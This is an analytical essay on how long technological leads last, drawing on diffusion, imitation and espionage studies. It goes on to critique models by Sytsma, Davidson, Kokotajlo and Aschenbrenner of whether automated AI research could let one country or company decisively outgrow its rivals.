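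In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, asked readers of LessWrong how often one organisation is three or more years ahead of its nearest competitor, excluding niches in which nobody else wanted to compete. Such leads exist. ASML has had no competitor in EUV machines since chips made with them went on sale in 2019. SpaceX first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in December 2015, and Blue Origin became the second company to do so in November 2025. But these examples don't show how common long leads are, because nobody has kept a list of the forgotten leads that lasted only a year or two.

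### Adoption across countries

Economists have much larger samples than military historians. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. They adopted newer technologies sooner after invention. The average was 47 years in a 2008 draft of the paper and 41 in a study by Fink and colleagues, who added recent digital and energy technologies. The estimates are fairly stable, though all three come from much the same model.

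Comin and Hobijn needed a model because few countries recorded when the first telephone or tractor arrived. They used statistics on how much people used each technology over time, assumed that use follows a similar curve everywhere, and inferred from each country's curve when the technology had probably arrived. If a country's use grew in an unusual way, for example because of a war, the inferred date could be wrong by many years.

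Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri extended this model in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2018), which covers 25 technologies and 139 countries. They estimated adoption lags and intensity of use separately. A later start moves a country's curve to the right of the common one, and less intensive use moves it below. Suppose telephone use in two countries follows the same curve, except that one country started 20 years later and has half as many telephones per head at the same stage. As growth levels off, the effect of the late start fades, but that country still has half as many telephones per head.

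Comin and Mestieri found that, over two centuries, poor countries came closer to rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. Later adoption accounts for much of the widening of the income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, and lower use accounts for the widening in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri attribute low use to obstacles such as policies that distort particular industries or make new methods costly to adopt.

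Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converged at an average of 4 percent a year, which gives a gap a half-life of about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. If the sample were split evenly between the two groups, the rate would be about 2 percent for the older technologies and 6 percent for the newer ones, with half-lives of about 35 and 12 years. Even the faster rate is less than half the 14 percent that Sytsma uses as an illustration for two rival blocs. His rate could still be right for two great powers that compete directly, since most countries in the sample were not trying to overtake a rival.

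Comin and colleagues also found that countries rank in much the same order across technologies. A country that is late with electricity tends to be late with cars and computers too. This suggests that a lag depends more on the country than on the technology, which fits Abramovitz's idea of social capability.

Part of the apparent speed-up may come from the date the data end. If a technology appeared in 1985 and the records stop in 2005, no recorded lag can exceed 20 years, because later adopters are not yet in the sample. Older technologies such as the railway have had time to show lags of a century. This cannot explain the whole decline, though. Mobile phones went on sale around 1980 and had reached nearly every country by the early 2000s, so few slow adopters are missing from their average.

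The 45-year figure is a poor guide to a contest between powers for two reasons. It is measured from invention rather than from the leader's first use, so it includes any time the leader itself took to adopt the technology. It also weights every country equally, so Norway and Nepal count as much as the Soviet Union, although neither was trying to catch the United States.

### Copying between firms

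Firms learn about one another's work much faster than countries adopt technologies. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. They learned from shared suppliers and customers, patents, employees who changed jobs, and products they bought and took apart. Mansfield relied on what managers believed their rivals knew, and managers may not notice every leak.

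Rivals take longer to copy a product than to learn about it. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products from American firms in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Imitation cost about 65 percent as much as developing the original and took about 70 percent as long. In about one case in seven, it cost at least as much as the original development. Patents made imitation more expensive, but competitors still imitated about 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years.

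Mansfield's two sets of figures together show how much a lead depends on when the rival starts. If a product takes four years to develop, an imitator needs about 2.8 years. An imitator that starts as soon as it hears of the decision to develop the product, 15 months in, finishes at almost the same time as the leader. One that waits until a year after the product goes on sale finishes 3.8 years behind. Rivals often wait because many development projects fail and they would rather not pay to repeat a failure.

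Competitors also seem to be entering new markets sooner than they once did. Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort's *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887–1986* (2001) measures the time between first sale and the entry of competitors for 46 major new products. This averaged almost 33 years for products from around 1900 and 3.4 years for those from 1967 to 1986, halving roughly every 25 years. Agarwal and Gort attribute the decline mainly to knowledge and skilled people moving more easily between firms.

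This decline and Gilli and Gilli's claim that copying has become harder can both be true. A competitor's first sale ends a monopoly but not necessarily a lead, since the newcomer's product may be worse. Gilli and Gilli asked how long it takes to match the best weapon in existence. Firms can enter a market faster than before while the best products become harder to equal, and jet engines seem to fit both trends. Agarwal and Gort's sample also consists of products that grew into substantial industries, which are the ones that attract competitors.

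Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave another reason for fast diffusion in a guest passage in Katja Grace's post. A small group with a better technology usually sells or leases it, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. A group that keeps it to itself has to do all further research alone, and the rest of the world will overtake it unless its advantage is big enough to make up for its small size. In wartime, the gain from sharing has to be weighed against the risk of strengthening an enemy, so he expects technology to stay within one country or coalition.

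Christiano's argument explains why commercial monopolies rarely last, but a firm can sell a product without revealing how to make it. ASML sells EUV machines to chipmakers in several countries, and none of its customers can build one.

### Stolen documents in East Germany

Large samples show how fast technologies spread but not why. Two groups of economists have used unusual episodes to isolate a single cause.

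In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) studied the reports that informants in the West sent to East German intelligence between 1970 and 1989. They matched the reports to industries and compared each industry's total factor productivity in East and West Germany. The gap narrowed more in industries that received more information. According to ITIF (2022), a Washington technology policy think tank, one standard deviation more information, roughly the difference between an average and a well-supplied industry, reduced the gap by 7.3 percentage points.

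"Industrial Espionage and Productivity" estimates that without espionage the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. An earlier version of the paper estimated that East German productivity would have been 10.3 percent lower. Citing that version, ITIF (2020) reports that West German productivity was still 3.6 times East Germany's. Combining this figure with the 13.3 percent estimate suggests that without espionage it would have been roughly 4.2 times East Germany's. In logarithms, espionage closed only about a tenth of the gap in two decades. At that pace, halving the gap would have taken well over a century.

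The programme still brought in an estimated €5.8 billion and cost only about €11 million, according to the earlier version. Returns were highest in electronics, where espionage raised productivity by 41 percent. But East Germany could not turn these gains into a competitive industry. It presented a one-megabit memory chip in 1988, when Japanese firms were already mass-producing them, and never made the chip in large numbers.

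Most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information. It was largest in industries already close to the West German level, where East German engineers could presumably understand what the spies sent. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017) notes that stolen technology often led the Soviet Union to dead ends, and that espionage competes with a country's own research. A government that can steal designs may stop paying engineers to learn how to make them.

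The estimate warrants caution because the intelligence service may have gathered most information for industries that the government was about to expand anyway, which would make espionage look more productive than it was. Socialist prices also make it hard to measure what East German factories produced. And East Germany was unusually well placed to use West German secrets, because the two countries had been one until 1945, with the same technical schools, industrial standards and language.

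### Translated books in Japan

Japanese engineers in 1870 were at a disadvantage because most technical books were in English, French or German, and Japanese had no settled words for many of the things they described. The government set up offices to translate foreign books from the 1850s, and the work expanded greatly after the Meiji Restoration of 1868 brought a modernising government to power.

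*Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) uses this effort to test whether countries could absorb industrial revolution technologies only if people could read about them in their own language. It estimates how much each industry stood to gain from those technologies by comparing descriptions of the industry with the text of British patents, then examines which industries gained ground in each country's exports.

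Industries with the most to gain from written technical knowledge did better in countries and colonies that had access to it, and no better elsewhere. In Japan, Juhász and colleagues found this pattern only after the government had made vast amounts of technical knowledge available in Japanese. In an earlier version, they put the threshold at as much technical knowledge as Germany had in 1870. *Not Lost In Translation* (2024), a summary of the work on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that Japan went from exporting unprocessed products to specialising in manufactures in less than 15 years.

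The timing is the strongest part of the evidence, because Japan had opened to trade in the 1850s and could have exported manufactures earlier if trade alone were enough. But Japan also built railways, banks and schools and hired thousands of foreign specialists, and some of these changes may have helped the same industries as the books did. And it is hard to credit the state with all the translation. More than fifty works on technology appeared in Japanese in the 1870s, and *Translating Technology in Japan's Meiji Enlightenment, 1870–1879* shows that many translators published their own work, helped by cheap printing and a lively book market.

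The age of the technology probably explains why these findings seem to conflict with the evidence that machines spread mainly when skilled workers moved. When Samuel Slater left England in 1789, Arkwright's spinning machines were less than 20 years old and few people had written down how to run them. By 1883, when Japan's first large modern cotton company began spinning, the industry was more than a century old. Its methods were in textbooks and its machines were for sale. By 1897, Japan exported more cotton yarn than it imported. Written knowledge can therefore help a distant follower catch up quickly with old methods, but a close rival who wants the newest methods still needs people who have used them.

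### Leads that never ended

Almost all of these samples share a weakness in that they contain only technologies that rivals wanted and eventually obtained. Bostrom could calculate a gap between the superpowers only when both had reached the goal, and Agarwal and Gort could measure the time until competitors entered only if competitors did enter. Leads that have not ended therefore tend to drop out of the averages. Hymans's average of about 17 years for later nuclear projects likewise covers only the three of ten that succeeded.

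Engineers who test light bulbs have the same problem. If they average only the bulbs that have burned out, they will underestimate how long bulbs last, because the best ones are still burning. A simple correction counts the time that every bulb has burned, including those still alight, and divides it by the number of failures:

average life = total time observed / number of failures.

This assumes that a bulb is equally likely to fail in any month. Bostrom's six gaps add up to 154 months, an average of about 26. No rival has yet matched the United States in landing people on the Moon, which it first did in July 1969, about 688 months ago. Including that lead raises the total to 842 months, but there are still only six cases of catching up. If rivals are also equally likely to catch up in any month, the estimated average rises to about 140 months, or almost 12 years. The median is less sensitive,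 rising from 20 months to 36.

The Moon also shows why leads that never ended are hard to interpret. The Soviet Union tried to land people there, but its rocket failed in all four test launches, and it cancelled the rocket in the 1970s. For decades afterward, no country thought a crewed landing worth the price. The American lead lasted partly because it was hard to match and partly because nobody was trying. Kokotajlo's exclusion of niches without competitors deals with part of this problem, but it could also remove leads so large that they discouraged rivals from competing.

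Samples can also miss short leads. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone with the American patent office on 14 February 1876. Lists of leads rarely include a lead of a few hours, which historians usually describe as simultaneous invention. Secret leads go unnoticed too, as the British one in cryptography did until the government disclosed it in 1997. These omissions push the average the other way, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

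### The first rival and the average country

Estimates of how long rivals take to copy a technology depend on whether they measure the first rival to succeed or the average one. In Bostrom's table, nine countries followed the United States in building a fission bomb. The first took four years, which ended the US monopoly, the last took 61, and the average was about 28. More than 180 other countries have never built one.

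The first rival would usually arrive early even if all rivals were equally capable. Suppose that *n* rivals work independently, and each has the same small chance, λ, of succeeding in any year. Each rival takes 1/λ years on average, but the first success comes after an average of

1 / (nλ)

years. If each takes 45 years on average, like the countries in Comin and Hobijn's sample, the leader can expect to keep its monopoly for 45 years against one rival, about 22 against two and four and a half against ten.

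Real rivals differ in speed and affect one another. The Soviet Union was much faster than an average country, so one determined rival was enough to end the atomic monopoly in four years. Followers also help one another, as when the Soviet Union gave China drawings and advisers for jet engines. Fast rivals and shared help both shorten the time until several countries have a technology. But high costs reduce the number of countries that try. Only two countries were competing to put people in space in the 1960s, and they did it within a month of each other, but no third country did so for 42 years.

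## Models of whether automated AI research would let a leader pull away

Some economists and AI researchers have asked whether rivals would still catch up if AI systems did the leader's research. This has not happened yet, so they have relied on models and analogies. They disagree mostly about how quickly a follower could copy what the leader's AI systems discovered.

### RAND's two-bloc model

Sytsma models a leading bloc and a following bloc after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do any job a person can. He tracks the leader's advantage in technology (how good its AI is), deployment (how much of the economy's work the AI does) and hardware (the chips, data centres and power that run it). He measures each advantage as a natural logarithm, as in the half-life formula.

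The leader begins with a head start in all three, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps in technology (*T*), deployment (*Z*) and hardware (*H*) follow three equations:

dT/dt = λT + βZ

dZ/dt = ρT − aZ

dH/dt = μY − bH

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which a gap changes per year. In the technology equation, λ describes how the size of the gap affects its growth. If the follower copies the leader, λ is negative and the gap shrinks. If better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it, λ is positive and the gap widens. The term βZ represents learning by doing, in which a bloc that uses more AI gains more data and experience for improving it.

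In the deployment equation, ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use, and *a* measures how fast the follower adopts the same uses. In the hardware equation, *Y* is the gap in income per head. A richer leader buys more chips, at a rate that depends on μ, while the follower builds its own hardware and shrinks the hardware gap at rate *b*.

When the leader has more uses for AI than it has chips to run it, Sytsma assumes the leader deploys AI more slowly and learns only from the AI it can run, so *H* replaces *Z* in the technology equation.

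When chips are plentiful, the gaps close only if λ is negative and

−λ × a > β × ρ.

In Sytsma's model, the technology and deployment gaps shrink as the follower copies and adopts the technology. They grow if the product of the two rates of shrinking is less than the product of β and ρ, the strengths of the two forces that widen them. In one illustration, each gap would shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year on its own, halving in about three and a half years, but feedback is very strong, with β and ρ both at 0.9. Since 0.04 is far less than 0.81, both gaps end up growing at about 0.7 a year, doubling about every year. A leader could therefore pull away even if its AI never sped up AI research, as long as widespread use improved the AI fast enough, which Sytsma calls a development flywheel.

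When chips are scarce, the main condition for the gaps to close becomes

−λ × (b − μ) > β × μ.

In the same illustration, *b* is 0.2 and μ is 0.1, so the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.09. The gaps still grow, but at only about 0.15 a year, which doubles them every four and a half years. A chip shortage slows the leader without stopping it, because the leader can keep using its extra income to buy more chips than the follower can afford. Slow investment in other kinds of capital, such as factories, also delays divergence but can't prevent it.

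### One gap on its own

Most of the model's behaviour comes from λ. Without learning by doing (β = 0), the technology equation is just dT/dt = λT, and its solution is

T(t) = T(0)e^(λt).

When λ is negative, this is the half-life formula again. At λ = +0.5 the log gap doubles every 1.4 years, so the ratio between leader and follower squares in that time. The table shows the ratio for a leader that starts 28 percent ahead, which is a log gap of 0.25. With each doubling of the gap, the ratio rises from 1.28 to 1.6, 2.7, 7.4 and 55, and it passes 100 after a little less than six years.

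| λ | What the log gap does | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | halves every 2.3 years | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| −0.14 | halves every 5 years | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| 0 | stays the same | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| +0.10 | doubles every 6.9 years | 1.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| +0.20 | doubles every 3.5 years | 2.0 | 6.3 | about 850,000 |
| +0.50 | doubles every 1.4 years | 21 | about 10^16 | – |

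Small differences in λ lead to very different results over 20 years. The largest results are impossible, so the equation can hold only for a while. Sytsma notes that if followers put more effort into copying as the gap widened, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times. Each run simulated 20 years, with most of the parameters chosen at random from wide ranges. He counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. Starting from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio in 20 years. By comparison, Britain's economy at its quickest outgrew the world's by about one percentage point a year.

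About half of the runs reached a hundredfold gap. The share ranged from 39 percent, with a 3-month head start and slow investment, to 62 percent, with a 24-month head start and quick investment. In another 28 percent of runs the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer. In the remaining 21 percent the gap was closing.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, λ was positive in 1,942, or 96 percent. In another 80, the leader reached that gap by spending its extra income on hardware, and in the remaining two, through the development flywheel alone. When λ was positive, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years, and some runs took only three, as Sytsma reports in a summary of the work. When λ was not positive, the median was about 14.5 years.

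He then let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its infrastructure construction. In "ecosystem containment", the follower persuades other countries to keep the leader's AI out of their markets, for example through technical standards and procurement rules. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each response, at each of three strengths, prevented within the 20 years.

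| Follower's response | λ positive: weak, medium, strong | λ not positive: weak, medium, strong |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 3%, 6%, 12% | 30%, 68%, 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.3%, 0.6%, 0.8% | 10%, 15%, 19% |

Acting earlier usually helped the follower. When λ was positive, a follower that started strong denial early prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps. Sytsma concludes that followers should not wait until they are certain that the leader is pulling away.

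### How much of the result comes from the assumptions

Sytsma drew λ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, a range that made it positive in about 62.5 percent of the runs. A hundredfold gap followed in about 78 percent of those runs, but in only about 5 percent of the others. A reader who put the chance of a positive λ at one in five, and otherwise accepted the ranges, would expect a hundredfold gap in about 20 percent of cases instead of 50.

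The one-variable equation alone comes close to the simulated results. If the leader gains 0.5 log points a year, the middle of Sytsma's range, a six-month head start gives it a log gap of 0.25. That gap can grow to a hundredfold lead within 20 years only if λ is above about 0.15, and about 44 percent of the range from −0.30 to 0.50 lies above that value. The last column repeats this calculation for each head start.

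| Length of head start | Simulated, slow investment | Simulated, quick investment | One-variable equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39% | 46% | 40% |
| 6 months | 45% | 53% | 44% |
| 12 months | 46% | 57% | 49% |
| 24 months | 58% | 62% | 53% |

The share of hundredfold runs therefore depends mostly on the range that Sytsma chose for λ. The lower end has some evidence behind it, because he took it from studies of how quickly research loses its value, which usually assume about 15 percent a year. He says the upper end has no historical precedent.

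He built the upper end in four steps. Software progress in AI has recently been equivalent to doubling the available computing power every six months, which is a log growth rate of about 1.4 a year. A 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggested that automated research might make software progress three to six times faster, and Sytsma used four, which adds three times the old rate. He assumed that half of software progress counts towards the overall quality of a bloc's AI, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives as a lasting gap after the follower has copied what it can:

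0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53.

The crucial assumption is that the follower fails to copy a quarter of the speed-up, and people who disagree about AI leads disagree about this fraction. If the follower failed to copy only a tenth, the upper end would be 0.21, and with a six-month head start, the one-variable share of hundredfold gaps would fall from 44 percent to about 13 percent. If the follower copied all of it, that share would be zero.

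The calculation also doesn't quite give a value for λ. A leader whose research runs four times as fast as its rival's adds a fixed amount to the log gap each year, however large the gap already is. In Sytsma's equation, λ multiplies the gap, so the leader's advantage in speed keeps increasing. A fixed speed advantage would fit a different equation,

dT/dt = g − kT,

where *g* is the leader's extra progress each year and *k* is the rate at which the follower copies. The gap rises until copying cancels the extra progress, and then stays at g/k. With Sytsma's other numbers, *g* is about 2.1. If the follower's copying halves the gap every two years, the leader settles about 400 times ahead. If it halves the gap every year, the leader settles about 20 times ahead, and if it does so every six months, about 4.5 times. These gaps are still large, but they don't keep growing. Sytsma's version would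 be right if every improvement in the leader's AI made its research faster still, which is what people usually mean by an intelligence explosion. But his figure of 0.5 does not come from an estimate of that effect.

Both versions assume that only the leader has automated its research, and Sytsma holds λ constant for 20 years. A follower a year or two behind would presumably automate its own research a year or two later, and the leader's speed advantage would then shrink or disappear.

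The range for λ also leaves out very fast copying. At its lowest value, −0.30, a gap takes 2.3 years to halve, but followers might copy software much faster. A half-life of six months would need a λ of about −1.4. If the range ran from −1.4 to 0.5, only about a quarter of the draws would be positive, and roughly a fifth of the runs would reach a hundredfold gap.

Starting positions matter too. Sytsma's leader starts level or ahead in technology, deployment and hardware. A real leader in technology might trail in electricity supply or in the number of factories that can use AI. He acknowledges in his summary that China's capacity to deploy AI and build infrastructure could give it an advantage even without the best models. In that case, some of the forces in his equations would help one country while others helped its rival.

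The follower's responses also have weak effects partly because of the model's assumptions. Strong denial lowers λ by only 0.06, while the average positive draw is 0.25. With the one-variable equation, a fivefold gap grows to a hundredfold gap in about 4.2 years at λ = 0.25 and about 5.5 years at λ = 0.19. This 1.3-year delay matches the average delay in the simulations. A policy that lowered λ by 0.2 would work much better, but the model does not show how large an effect real policies would have. It is hard to see how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would cut off the leader's chips. Today it is the leader, the United States, that restricts chip sales to the follower, China. A follower would need to control something the leader could not do without.

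Sytsma lists other limits. His two blocs do not trade, though capital may flow between them, and no third country joins either side. He assumes that AI systems reliably do what their owners want and that they can replace human workers in every task, though he shows in an appendix that relaxing the second assumption would not rule out a decisive advantage. He presents the results as a study of which forces matter, not as forecasts. The model is useful for that purpose because it shows that a lead could reinforce itself in more than one way, but its percentages are weak evidence of how likely that is.

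### When the largest bloc grows fastest

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AGI could let a leading country pull further ahead by making growth faster than exponential. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative sizes. With AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect a large acceleration.

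He represents this with the equation

Y(t) = Y(0) / (1 − kY(0)t),

in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose that one bloc has 60 percent of world output and grows at 3 percent a year, while the rest of the world has 40 percent and grows at 2 percent. The bloc's output is 1.5 times everyone else's at the start. It is 2.3 times as large after 20 years, 6 times after 30 and about 50 times after 33. A few months later the equation gives an infinite economy, so it must break down before then.

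The argument can also be put as a time lag. At 3 percent growth, a country whose output is 50 percent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the lag stays at 14 years. If their economies eventually double every two years, the leader will then be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

Davidson raises four objections to his own argument. The first is that countries that trade freely grow together. If the United States had a quarter of world output and the rest of the world traded as one bloc, the rest would grow faster. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

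He thinks the United States might reach that level if it led in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, he writes, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. He applies the increase to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which is about 1 to 3 today and would become 8 to 3, or 73 percent of world output.

The arithmetic is correct, but the precedent is weaker than it sounds. The eightfold rise, from 1 to 8 percent, took place between 1500 and 1900, and much of it came before factories and steam engines existed. By Maddison's figures, Britain's share roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870, and it less than doubled between 1820 and 1870, when British industry was most dominant. Davidson also combines a British share at purchasing power parity with an American share at market exchange rates. The table applies each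 British rise to both American starting points.

| American share today | Britain's rise, 1500–1900 | Britain's rise, 1700–1870 | Britain's rise, 1820–1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (market exchange rates) | 73% | 52% | 38% |
| 14.5% (purchasing power parity) | 58% | 36% | 23% |

Only three of the six results are above half, one of them barely. AI might raise output much faster than steam did, but then the case for an American majority would depend on what AI can do, and the British example would add little to it.

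Davidson also points out that, by his figures, the United States and its allies (the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia) already produce 50.5 percent of world output at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, their share is well under half. If they stayed together and led in AI, they could still expand their share, but they would not start with a clear majority.

### A second Great Divergence

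Historians call the period when industrial countries pulled away from the rest of the world the Great Divergence. In January 2026 the White House published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, in which the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, asked whether AI would cause another divergence if it proved as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. The council called AI's future effects uncertain and concentrated on current figures for investment, performance and adoption. CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence* described the paper as arguing that AI was likely to widen the gaps between countries, a stronger claim than the council made in its introduction. The council also set out what the Trump administration was doing to achieve American dominance in AI, so the paper makes a case for a policy as well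 as reviewing evidence.

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution does not clearly support a lasting lead for one power. Industrial countries pulled far ahead of China and India in the nineteenth century, but among them Britain lost its lead to the United States and Germany. AI could similarly widen the gap between countries that have it and those that don't, while the United States and China remain close to each other.

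### What a leader would have to give up

The second objection Davidson considers is that no country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, for example, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break would cut every country's output to a third, leaving their shares of world output unchanged. A country with more than half of world output would still be on course to outgrow the others, and if output were doubling every few weeks or months, it would soon recover the loss. It could also stop trading gradually, or use the threat of stopping to get better terms.

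The factor of three is only an illustration, and the assumption that everyone would lose equally is doubtful. A bloc that lacked lithography machines might lose far more than one that lacked coffee or cotton. Whether a majority of output is enough depends on which goods the minority makes.

Davidson also considers whether outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners could combine to leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25, and partners who foresaw this might refuse to begin. He answers that a common ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

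He finds technological diffusion the hardest objection to answer. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a strong and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether a country would do that. An American-led alliance might extend existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup and used obedient AI systems to run the government might also try to keep its technology from spreading.

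Even then, the lead might not last. Davidson expects technology eventually to reach its limits, after which slower countries would catch up. The leader could stay ahead by using its temporary advantage to take control of resources that nobody yet owns, above all solar energy in space, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources.

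He also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. He supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories and has nine months before rivals match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake that, reaching $512 trillion after nine months. He at first bet against this, because he expected physical capital to take about a year to double soon after AGI. He later thought it somewhat more plausible, because the company might develop much better AI before it started building.

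### Would secrecy work?

If Davidson's conclusion is right, whether a leader pulls away depends mainly on how well it keeps its secrets. Automated research could make secrecy easier because fewer people would have practical knowledge to take elsewhere. A laboratory's owners might also find it easier to stop AI systems from leaking information than to stop thousands of employees from changing jobs, and a rival could not place a human spy among the AI systems. Better AI might also protect the laboratory's computers against the follower's hackers.

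The speed of research could help the leader too. Suppose that foreign engineers need a year to take a product apart and learn how to make it. If the leader's technology advances at its old pace, they are a year behind when they finish. If it advances 100 times as fast, they have learned to make something 100 years out of date by the old standard. But the follower may have AI as well. Let *C* be the time it once took to copy a product, and suppose that AI makes the leader's inventing *m* times as fast and the follower's copying *n* times as fast. By the time the follower has copied the product, the leader has made

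C × m / n

years' worth of progress at the old pace. If AI speeds up both equally, the follower is no worse off than before. If the leader invents 100 times as fast and the follower copies only 10 times as fast, a one-year job leaves the follower ten years behind.

Copying starts with more information than inventing, so equally good AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. But the follower's AI might be worse, so the dispute over secrecy depends largely on how good that AI is when the leader first automates its research. A follower a few months behind may have nearly the same tools, unless the leader's AI improves enormously in those months. A country with no AI of its own could fall too far behind to catch up.

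Even a laboratory that keeps its research secret has to sell products to earn money, and those products spread knowledge. Davidson observes that OpenAI made it much easier for others to build similar systems when it announced its o1 model with a chart showing how results improved with more computing time per answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek then developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American companies' training methods. When a company sells access to its AI, rivals can also collect its answers and train their own models on them. Chips, phones and robots are even harder to protect because buyers can take them apart.

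The factories may also be abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI systems direct German workers in German factories to make new robots. AI supplies thinking, but most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would gain a great deal from such arrangements. The robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. If the American government banned such sales, its companies would lose most of their foreign revenue, perhaps to Chinese competitors. The government would have to make the country poorer in the short run to increase its later share of world output.

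Foreigners who use a technology do not always learn how to make it, as ASML's customers show. Davidson asks whether American companies could tell their AI systems not to help foreigners copy their technology, and whether they might gradually buy up foreign factories. Either could slow the technology's spread. An AI company with no competitors would have the strongest reason to do both, while several rival companies would probably compete by offering foreign customers more help.

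Past evidence suggests that blocking spies alone would do little to preserve a lead. Espionage closed only about a tenth of the productivity gap between East and West Germany in two decades. In many cases the movement of skilled people mattered more, and automation would reduce that movement. But rivals would still learn from published results, trade and purchased machines unless the leader restricted them, which would hurt its own companies.

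Automated research would also make theft more valuable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, that China could steal the key methods from American laboratories because their security was poor. It could also steal a finished AI system that does research and use it to start its own accelerated research. The leader would keep more of its secrets in one place and fewer in people's heads. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted much tighter security, and expected American companies to be comfortably ahead if they achieved it.

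### Whether a small lead could be decisive

Much of the debate concerns leads of a few months or years. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that such leads could be enough for a decisive strategic advantage even if AI improved gradually. Kokotajlo was responding to people who expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many groups advance together, copy and trade with one another, and form coalitions against whoever gets ahead.

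His argument depends on how much progress fits into a year. If AI made technology advance 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would contain as much progress as 30 years do now. At 100 times the speed, a lead of 3.6 months would. A 30-year lead in weapons has often been overwhelming, so even a short lead might be decisive if progress were fast enough. The leading project could also extend its lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everyone else's.

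The argument fails if leaks speed up as much as progress does, because the leader would then be no further ahead than it is today. Within a few months, he decided that part of the argument was wrong. If many projects share in the progress, they can learn from one another while the leader has to rely more on its own discoveries, which makes it harder for any one project to pull away. He still thought a decisive lead was possible. Whether the leader pulls away therefore depends mainly on how much of the world's research it does. A laboratory responsible for a tenth of all progress would gain little by keeping its discoveries secret, but one responsible for most of it could gain a great deal.

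Aschenbrenner made the stronger claim that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. In the ground war, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He put the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He also expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, a little more than a tenfold speed-up. At ten times the speed, a one-year lead would equal 10 years of ordinary progress, so only leads of two to three years match his example.

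He added that "mere months" could be decisive if AI improved very quickly. By the same arithmetic, a three-month lead would match a 25-year lead only if progress were about 100 times as fast as now. That is possible if superintelligent systems could invent weapons with little testing, but armed forces would still have to build, test and deploy them within those three months. China's jet engines took years to get from prototype to production. Software, including tools for attacking computer networks, would not face the same delay, so a short lead is most likely to matter in software.

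The Gulf War is also a poor guide to a contest between great powers. Iraq could not build the weapons that defeated it and had no nuclear weapons. China makes its own stealth aircraft and advanced chips, and could strike American cities with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could overcome even nuclear deterrence, for example by finding submarines that are now almost undetectable or producing thousands of interceptors for every missile. He presents this as a plausible result of very rapid research, but nobody has shown that it would work. A government that believed its deterrent was about to fail would also have a strong reason to act before the leader was ready.

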